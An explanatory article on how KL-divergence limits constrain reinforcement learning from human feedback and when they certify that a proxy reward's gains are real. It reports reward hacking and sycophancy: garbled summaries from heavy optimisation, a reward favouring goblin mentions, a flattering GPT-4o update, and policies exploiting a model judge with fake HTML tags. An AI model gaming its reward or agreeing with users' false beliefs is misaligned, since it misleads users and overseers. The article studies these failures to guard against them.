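# KL divergence limits in reward optimisation and when they show that a proxy reward can be trusted

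## Learned rewards and the distance between two policies

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text and imitate good examples, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, because developers either write the scoring system by hand or fit it to a limited number of human judgements. Training hard to raise the score can therefore produce bad answers that score highly. A common safeguard limits how far the trained model may move from the model it started as, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler described in 1951.

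### Policies and reward models

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given an input. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every text y that could follow. The reference policy, π₀, is the starting model from which researchers measure divergence. They also call it the base, initial or SFT policy, after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of training.

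The score typically comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built an influential early example at OpenAI, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they released 64,832 such comparisons. They fitted a reward r so that, for a post x, the chance of a person preferring summary y to summary y′ equals σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is called the Bradley–Terry model. A summary has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

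The formula uses only differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The preference labels are also noisy. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

### The error in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score into two parts:

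U = V + X

U is the proxy reward, the number that training maximises. V is the true reward, the quality people want. X is the reward error, U minus V. There is always some error because data are limited and human judges have biases. Nobody can measure V or X directly from an answer, and collecting many human judgements is expensive, so experimenters often use a large "gold" reward model in place of V. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then compute both U and V for any answer.

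U includes the error X, so training can raise U by raising X. If the outputs with the largest errors are also poor outputs, V falls while U rises. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labellers' ratings dropped below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward became negatively correlated with human preference. One heavily trained policy summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by swearing and pleas for help. Its summaries of other posts had much the same wording. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for the stage at which the proxy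 reward still rises while the true reward falls.

Even the team's better reward models made visible errors. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model used in training scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges favoured it about three-quarters of the time. Other errors stay hidden for longer. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company had noticed these mentions months before it found the cause.

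Errors in a learned reward can come from the human raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when raters favour answers that agree with the user. The reward model learns this bias, and optimisation then makes agreement with false beliefs more common whenever agreeing answers are overrepresented among the reference policy's highest-scoring outputs. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified this behaviour.

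In a toy version of this problem, with invented numbers, a user states a false belief and a model has only three possible replies.

| Reply | True reward V | Error X | Proxy reward U | Reference policy π₀ | Trained policy π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agrees | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Training has moved almost all the probability of a correction to agreement. The average proxy reward rises from 0.85 to about 1.59, while the average true reward falls from 0.40 to −0.58.

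### KL divergence by hand

The calculation starts from the density ratio, an output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. For the three replies the ratios are 0.02, 1 and 5.9. The KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference policy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

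For the toy policies this comes to

0.01 × log 0.02 + 0.40 × log 1 + 0.59 × log 5.9 = −0.039 + 0 + 1.047 = 1.008 nats.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A divergence of one nat means that the trained policy's outputs are, on a geometric average, e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Individual terms in the sum can be negative, as the first one is here, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

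Swapping the two policies gives a different answer:

0.50 × log 50 + 0.40 × log 1 + 0.10 × log (1/5.9) = 1.956 + 0 − 0.177 = 1.779 nats.

The two figures differ because each calculation weights outputs by a different policy's probabilities. The lost correction hardly affects the first figure, because the trained policy almost never produces it, but it dominates the second, because the reference policy produced it half the time. If the trained policy dropped corrections altogether and agreed 60% of the time, the first figure would rise only to 1.075 nats, while the second would be infinite. KL(π‖π₀) does become infinite if the trained policy can produce any output that the reference policy cannot. A limit on KL(π‖π₀) therefore does little to prevent a policy from dropping old behaviour, but it tightly restricts outputs that the reference policy would almost never have produced.

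Machine-learning papers confusingly call KL(π‖π₀), the first calculation, the "reverse" KL, and the other order the "forward" KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse form as the traditional choice for keeping a language model near its reference policy. Writers on the subject generally mean the reverse form when they say "the KL" with no adjective.

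The sum is quick to work out for three replies, but for a real language model it has a term for every possible text and can't be computed in full. Researchers instead sample answers from the trained policy and average the log density ratios. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative. The divergence also depends on the prompt, so published values are normally averages over a set of prompts.

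### From tokens to whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text so far. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log density ratio of an answer is the sum of the log density ratios of its tokens. Averaging over the trained policy's answers then gives

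KL(whole answer) = Σₜ E[KL between the two next-token distributions at position t],

where the average E runs over openings that the trained policy itself has written. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof. The identity is exact, with no assumption that tokens are independent.

It also means that a divergence that looks negligible per token can be large per answer. For example, changing an even choice between two words to a 57–43 choice gives a divergence of roughly 0.01 nats. At that rate per token, the divergence adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 5 nats over 500. At 5 nats, a typical answer is about 150 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) derives a bound on how much two models can differ in the chance that two independent answers to the same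 prompt match. At a fixed KL per token, the bound loosens with the square root of the answer's length, and it becomes uninformative once the whole-answer KL reaches 1 nat. The divergence per token was far larger for the policy that wrote the garbled Reddit summaries. Its KL was 250 on a task that called for fewer than 48 tokens, which is more than 5 nats per token.

A per-token average can also mislead because the change is rarely spread evenly. An average of 0.01 nats per token could come from a small shift at every token or from a shift of one nat at one token in a hundred. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that cannot exceed log 2, so that a few extreme positions would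 not dominate the statistics. On competition mathematics, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence under one training recipe, and more than 98% under another. When the team let the original model write and swapped in a small fraction of tokens sampled from the trained model, they progressively recovered the gain in accuracy. When they let the trained model write and swapped in a similarly small number of tokens from the original, the gain disappeared.

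### Best-of-n

A reward model can also steer outputs without any training. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure amounts to a new policy, so it has a KL divergence from the reference policy too. The usual formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

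The derivation is short if no two outputs have the same score. Let u be an output's percentile, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher. The best of n draws falls at or below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density ratio at percentile u is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over winning outputs, where log u averages −1/n, so it equals log n − (n−1)/n. No output becomes more than n times as probable as before, and when n is large, each doubling adds just under 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues used the formula to place best-of-n on the same scale as reinforcement learning, and with n = 60,000 they reached only about 10 nats.

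For the three-reply example, we can also compute the true value by ranking the replies on U and working out how often each one wins.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL, three-reply example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 |

The true KL levels off because the reference policy agrees with the user 10% of the time. Once best-of-n almost always picks the agreeing reply, the density ratio is about 10 and the KL is about log 10, or 2.30 nats. Further draws only produce more copies of the same reply.

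Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound for every n and every prompt. If no single output has a probability above δ under the reference policy, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. For n = 1,000, this requires every possible answer to have a probability far below one in a million. Long free-form answers should usually meet that condition, since any particular wording of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable, but short factual answers do not. With Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at n of only about 20. Reward curves that use the formula for best-of-n can therefore overstate its distance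 from the reference policy but not understate it, and a given reward may have required less KL divergence than the plot suggests.

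## How KL limits are applied during training

Developers use KL divergence for two purposes when they train a policy with reinforcement learning. A trust region keeps each update close to the previous version of the policy, so that estimates made from the previous version's samples still hold. A KL penalty or KL budget keeps the whole run close to a fixed reference policy, because the reward model may be wrong about outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce. Many runs use both. A run can stay within a strict trust region at every update and still end up far from the reference policy.

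### Trust regions

A training algorithm draws answers from the current policy, π_old, and estimates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt. The algorithm then weights these answers by the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) to judge a new policy π without drawing more answers. This gives L(π), an estimate of the average reward π would earn. The estimate is reliable while the ratios stay near 1. If π favours answers that π_old almost never wrote, the estimate depends on a few samples with very large weights. Tasks with many steps add another error, because π may reach situations that π_old never reached.

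*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, limits these errors by limiting the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The method rests on a lower bound, which *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out as a theorem:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max KL(π_old‖π)

Here J(π) is the average reward that π actually earns, C is a constant, and the maximum is over the situations the policy can face. The right-hand side equals J(π_old) when π = π_old, so an update that raises the right-hand side must also raise J. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models trained on checkable answers and notes that it holds whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence. The proof uses only the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and Pinsker's inequality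 caps that distance at √(KL/2) for either order.

Checking the maximum KL over every situation is impractical, so TRPO limits the average KL to a small number δ. In its experiments, performance was similar with either limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) calls the set of policies that satisfy the average limit the "trust region". It notes that updates inside this region usually improve performance despite the approximation, and it derives a worst-case bound, which depends on δ, on how much an update can reduce performance.

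Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later variant of TRPO, replaces the constraint with a penalty or with clipping (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). With clipping, PPO maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where r is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. If ε is 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 for a better-than-average answer does not increase the objective further, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 for a worse-than-average answer. This removes the incentive for a large change but does not strictly forbid one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning models, keeps the clipping but estimates the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.4. The higher upper limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase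 more, which encourages the model to explore.

 

A trust region does not protect against a bad reward. J in the bound is the average of whatever reward the algorithm receives. If that is the proxy reward, the theorem guarantees only that the average proxy reward will rise, and the true reward may still fall at every update.

Small updates can also quickly add up to a large divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.1. No single update moves the policy by more than 0.0012 nats. After 50 updates, the policy agrees 93% of the time and its divergence from the reference policy is 1.9 nats, although the divergences of the individual updates sum to only about 0.04 nats. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so ten equal steps in one direction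 produce roughly a hundred times the divergence of one step.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

To limit the total distance, developers measure divergence from a policy that stays fixed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on human comparisons and subtracted a penalty from the score of each answer:

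R(x,y) = U(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the KL divergence. An answer that is 5.9 times as probable as under the reference policy loses about 1.77β, while an answer that has become less probable gets a bonus.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs, and it stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty encouraged coherence and relevance. Only the second reason is about protecting against reward error. To address the same problem, the team also collected labels on the current policy's outputs during training and retrained the reward model. This helped with summarisation but made little difference to the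 style tasks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at β = 0 and β = 2.

### The best policy under a penalty

The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Define a candidate policy

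π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof. Reweighting by exp(U/β) is called exponential tilting. It is also the starting point of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model.

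For the three replies introduced earlier, with proxy rewards of 0.5, 1 and 2, tilting gives these policies:

| Policy | Corrects the user | Changes the subject | Agrees | KL (nats) | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 1.92 | −0.91 |

The proxy reward for agreement is 1.5 higher than for correction. Tilting therefore multiplies the odds of agreement against correction by exp(1.5), about 4.5, when β is 1, and by exp(6), about 403, when β is 0.25. The true reward falls even when β is 1, because the proxy ranks the replies in the wrong order, and a larger β would only make the fall smaller.

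Tilting also gives the highest possible average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. The trained policy in the earlier example had an average proxy reward of about 1.59 at 1.008 nats. A tilted policy with the same divergence reaches about 1.63.

### Choosing β or a budget

A KL budget sets a cap K on the divergence, and training maximises the average proxy reward within that cap. The solution is again a tilted policy. If another policy had a higher average proxy reward with no more divergence, it would also have a higher penalised reward, which contradicts the proof above. The tilted policy's divergence rises steadily as β falls, so each achievable budget corresponds to one β. In the example, a budget of 0.15 nats corresponds to β = 1 and a budget of 1.88 nats to β = 0.25. The largest useful budget is log 10, or 2.30 nats, at which point the policy always agrees. At the optimum, a small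 increase in the budget raises the average proxy reward by about β per nat.

If the KL budget limits the average over many prompts, all prompts share the same β, and the policy moves further on prompts where the proxy reward varies more. Capping each prompt separately would require a separate β for each.

The formula depends only on U/β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

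Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each KL and found a significant gap after two million training samples, which longer training largely closed. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The team's solution was a controller that adjusts β during training:

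e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 6.6, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the divergence is 9 nats, clipping limits e to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one adjustment. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 adjustments. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

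A controller that adapts β can react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β moved far from its starting policy. The penalty then grew large enough to dominate the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. Developers can also stop training at a chosen divergence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early.

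### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimal policy π* can be read as the reference policy after a Bayesian update on evidence from the reward. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. In the tilting formula for π*, the reference policy is the prior, exp(U/β) acts as the likelihood, and dividing by Z does the rescaling. A smaller β gives the evidence from the reward more weight.

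The Bayesian reading explains why a penalty can be useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. A model asked for a story would write the same story every time. The Bayesian target keeps a spread of outputs. For example, if the only requirement is that the model never swears, the target removes every output containing a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

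Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one in training. A KL penalty defines a target, but Bayes' rule doesn't make that target good if the likelihood is wrong. In the toy example, the policy at β = 0.25 is a correct Bayesian update on false evidence that agreement is the best reply.

The prior does help where the reference policy has information that the reward model lacks. Garbled text is improbable under a good reference policy, so it needs a very high score to become common. Flattery may already be common under the reference policy, in which case the prior does much less to limit it. The Bayesian reading also doesn't specify how much weight the evidence should get. A statistician would derive that weight from a model of how the labels and their errors arose, whereas developers usually find β by trial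 and error. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on such settings.

### Estimating KL and its gradient

An algorithm has to estimate the penalty from sampled answers. Three estimators are common, all described in a blog post by John Schulman, and each uses the density ratio ρ = π/π₀ of a sampled output:

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

If the trained policy can still produce everything the reference policy can, the average of 1/ρ over the trained policy's outputs is 1. The extra terms in k3 then cancel on average, so k1 and k3 both give the right KL. k2 is only an approximation and works best when the policies are close. The values for the trained policy in the earlier example are as follows.

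| Reply | Probability under π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.01 | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.09 |
| Changes the subject | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees | 0.59 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 1.008 | 1.006 | 1.008 |

Developers often prefer k3 because it can't be negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, but it can vary more when the policies are far apart. Here the variance of k3 is about 20, against about 1 for k1, because a rare correction contributes 45 nats. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that in language models that generate text by diffusion, k3 magnified errors in the estimated probabilities and made training unstable, while k2 stayed smooth. Amini and colleagues developed a lower-variance alternative to the simple estimate and found that it made training more stable.

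An accurate estimate of KL does not guarantee the right training signal. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters changes the objective fastest. Changing the parameters affects the average KL in two ways: it changes the value of k for each output, and it changes how often the policy produces each output. The full gradient includes both effects:

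∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

If a developer adds the KL estimator k to the loss, which the software differentiates directly, k contributes only E[∇k] to the update. It contributes only E[k ∇log π] if the developer instead subtracts it from the reward as a fixed number.

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1, so it adds noise but no penalty. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), with the two policies swapped. This gradient comes entirely from the extra terms in k3, 1/ρ − 1. Multiplying them by any constant leaves the average KL estimate correct but multiplies the strength of the penalty by that constant. Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though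 k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

These results treat an answer as a single output. Tang and Munos point out that summing separate per-token losses misses part of the gradient, even with k2, because an early token also affects the divergence at later tokens.

Swapping the policies in the KL penalty changes the optimum. With β = 0.25, a penalty on KL(π₀‖π) would leave the toy policy correcting the user 8% of the time, compared with 1% under exponential tilting. In practice, the difference depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the resulting divergence was small, and k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the divergence was large at the start, and k3 in the loss did little to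 reduce it.

Shah and colleagues found larger differences in their mathematics runs. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and k1 in the loss often made training unstable. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, but k1 in the reward gave better final accuracy. At β = 0.05, its accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was higher by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. With a Llama model, it was higher by 16% and 4%. These comparisons hold β fixed, so some of the gap may reflect different amounts of divergence. Tang and Munos accounted for this by plotting reward against KL.

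### Dropping the penalty or resetting the reference

Many training runs for reasoning models now have no KL penalty. Their reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, so developers have less reason to doubt it. Learning to reason at length may also require moving far from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

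Ackermann and colleagues tested the choice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two small Qwen models. A rule checked the answers in some runs, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the correct answer, judged them in others. The figures are true accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
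| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and barely changed the larger model's. With the model judge, the larger model did far worse than before training unless it had a penalty. Policies trained without one had learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The results fit the idea that a penalty is most useful when the reward is easy to exploit, although the judge was unusually weak. A different method, which penalises large gradients to avoid narrow peaks in the reward, beat the KL penalty in all four settings.

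A KL penalty can still be useful when a reliable checker grades the answers. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems that combine text and images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on reasoning for most of the run, but its reasoning later declined and it did worse on general tasks. The team attributed this to forgetting. They kept the penalty but weakened it for correct answers to hard questions. Correct answers receive about 74% of the normal penalty if the model fails half its attempts at a question, and about 24% if it fails nine in ten.

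The penalty can also stabilise runs that sample from an out-of-date copy of the policy, which is a common way to speed up training. Shah and colleagues found that using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised such runs when they were unstable without a penalty. This benefit has little to do with whether the reward can be trusted.

NVIDIA's team kept a very small KL penalty, with β = 0.0001. They argued that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent reasoning. They periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, because the penalty came to dominate the loss and hold back learning. Over the whole of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The team also changed the training data, the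 reward and the number of samples between stages, so it is unclear how much of those gains came from the resets. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) also updated the reference during training.

After a reset, the penalty limits divergence from the new reference instead of from the original policy, π₀. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies its reference by exp(U/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In Bayesian terms, each reset counts the same evidence again. Four rounds at β = 1 take the toy policy to the β = 0.25 row of the earlier table. No round moves it more than 0.19 nats from its current reference, yet it ends 1.88 nats from the original. A small divergence from the latest reference is therefore weak evidence of the total distance.

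Real runs do not behave exactly like this calculation. On Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that no fixed β matched this. They attribute the gain to long training between resets, which moved the policy into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. But on a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly worse for a 1.5-billion one, and 3.6 percentage points worse for a 3-billion one.

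## How much reward change a KL budget allows

If a trained policy stays within K nats of the reference policy, and extreme values of a score are rare enough under the reference policy, the average score can change by only a limited amount. In the most useful case, the limit grows with the square root of K. Such limits apply to the proxy reward, the true reward and the reward error, but only the limit on the error can show that the policy has improved the true reward.

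### The entropy inequality

Let f be any number that depends on the answer to a fixed prompt. Write E₀ for an average over the reference policy's answers and E_π for an average over the trained policy's answers. For any t above 0, the entropy inequality states that

E_π[f] − E₀[f] ≤ (K + log E₀[exp(t(f − E₀[f]))]) / t,

where K is KL(π‖π₀) or any budget that caps it. Let g = f − E₀[f], which averages zero under the reference policy, and let π_t be the reference policy tilted by exp(tg), with Z = E₀[exp(tg)]. The proof starts from the identity already used to find the best policy under a KL penalty, now with g as the reward and β = 1/t:

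E_π[g] − KL(π‖π₀)/t = (log Z)/t − KL(π‖π_t)/t.

KL(π‖π_t) is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the right-hand side. Moving KL(π‖π₀)/t to the right then gives the inequality.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains this identity for a finite set of outputs. The inequality is exact only if π = π_t, because otherwise the dropped term is nonzero.

In the three-reply example, tilting with β = 1 corresponds to t = 1. The KL is 0.148 nats and the log term is 0.125. Their sum, 0.273, is exactly the rise in the average proxy reward. The log term is also the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the optimum, the gain in proxy reward is always β times the sum of the two KL divergences.

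The inequality holds for any policy, regardless of how it was trained, if the KL is finite and the average E₀[exp(tf)] is finite for at least one t above 0. If f has a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite for every t above 0, and the inequality gives no limit.

### Sub-Gaussian scores

A score f is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every t, positive or negative,

log E₀[exp(t(f − E₀[f]))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

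A Gaussian score with standard deviation σ satisfies this condition with equality. In general, the condition limits large deviations from the average as a Gaussian tail would, so the chance of a score more than s above average is at most exp(−s²/2σ²). The scale σ is never smaller than the score's standard deviation and can be much larger. A score that always lies in an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with scale w/2.

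Putting the definition into the entropy inequality gives

E_π[f] − E₀[f] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second term large. The sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

E_π[f] − E₀[f] ≤ σ√(2K).

The same argument applied to −f shows that the average also cannot fall by more than σ√(2K). The limit is σ at 0.5 nats, 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. Mroueh (2024) derived this limit for language models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* to explain why experimenters had measured gains that grow roughly as the square root of KL. He stresses that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the limit, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed under the reference policy.

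With many prompts, the limit still holds if K is the divergence averaged over prompts and a single σ is large enough for every prompt. Each score must be compared with the average score for its own prompt, since training changes the answers but not the prompts. K must also be the divergence over whole answers, not per token.

Whether real scores are sub-Gaussian is an empirical question. Mroueh points out that reward models typically end in a linear layer, so their design does not bound the score.

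### Limits on the proxy, the truth and the error

Let ΔU, ΔV and ΔX be the changes in average proxy reward, true reward and reward error from the reference policy to the trained one. The σ√(2K) limit applies to each change, with its own scale σ_U, σ_V or σ_X. In the three-reply example, the trained policy is 1.008 nats from the reference, and each scale is half the range of the corresponding quantity.

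| Quantity | Range | Scale | Largest possible change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward U | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 | 1.06 | +0.74 |
| True reward V | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1.42 | −0.98 |
| Reward error X | −0.5 to 3 | 1.75 | 2.48 | +1.72 |

The limit on U is the most that the score can rise, including gains that come from error. The limit on V means that when K is small, the trained policy cannot be much worse on average than an acceptable reference policy, even if the proxy is useless, but it cannot be much better either.

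The limit on X is more informative, because developers can combine it with the proxy gain that they observe. Since U = V + X, the true gain is ΔV = ΔU − ΔX, and therefore

ΔV ≥ ΔU − σ_X√(2K).

Error can inflate the average score by at most σ_X√(2K), so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. If the proxy reward rises by 3 points at 2 nats and σ_X is 1, error explains at most 2 points and the true reward has risen by at least 1. This guarantee holds for every policy within the budget, including one that an optimiser has found by searching for errors.

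The certificate is often inconclusive. The proxy gain is at most σ_U√(2K), so the certificate can prove an improvement only if the error's scale is smaller than the proxy's. In the three-reply example, the error's scale is larger, and the certificate shows only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 1.75.

Developers also need to know σ_X, which a reward model's average error on a test set does not provide. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of answer, which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 attempts and which receives 10 points too many. A test on 1,000 answers would miss the problem about nine times in ten. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.1, but its sub-Gaussian scale, σ_X, is about 2.3. With a budget of one nat, a policy can produce the faulty answer about 16% of the time, which inflates the average score by about 1.6 points. A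 developer who used the standard deviation as σ_X would calculate a limit of 0.14 points.

### Longer tails and best-of-n

Some scores have longer tails than a Gaussian but are still light-tailed. Mroueh also covers "sub-gamma" scores, which satisfy a weaker condition with a second constant c:

log E₀[exp(t(f − E₀[f]))] ≤ t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c.

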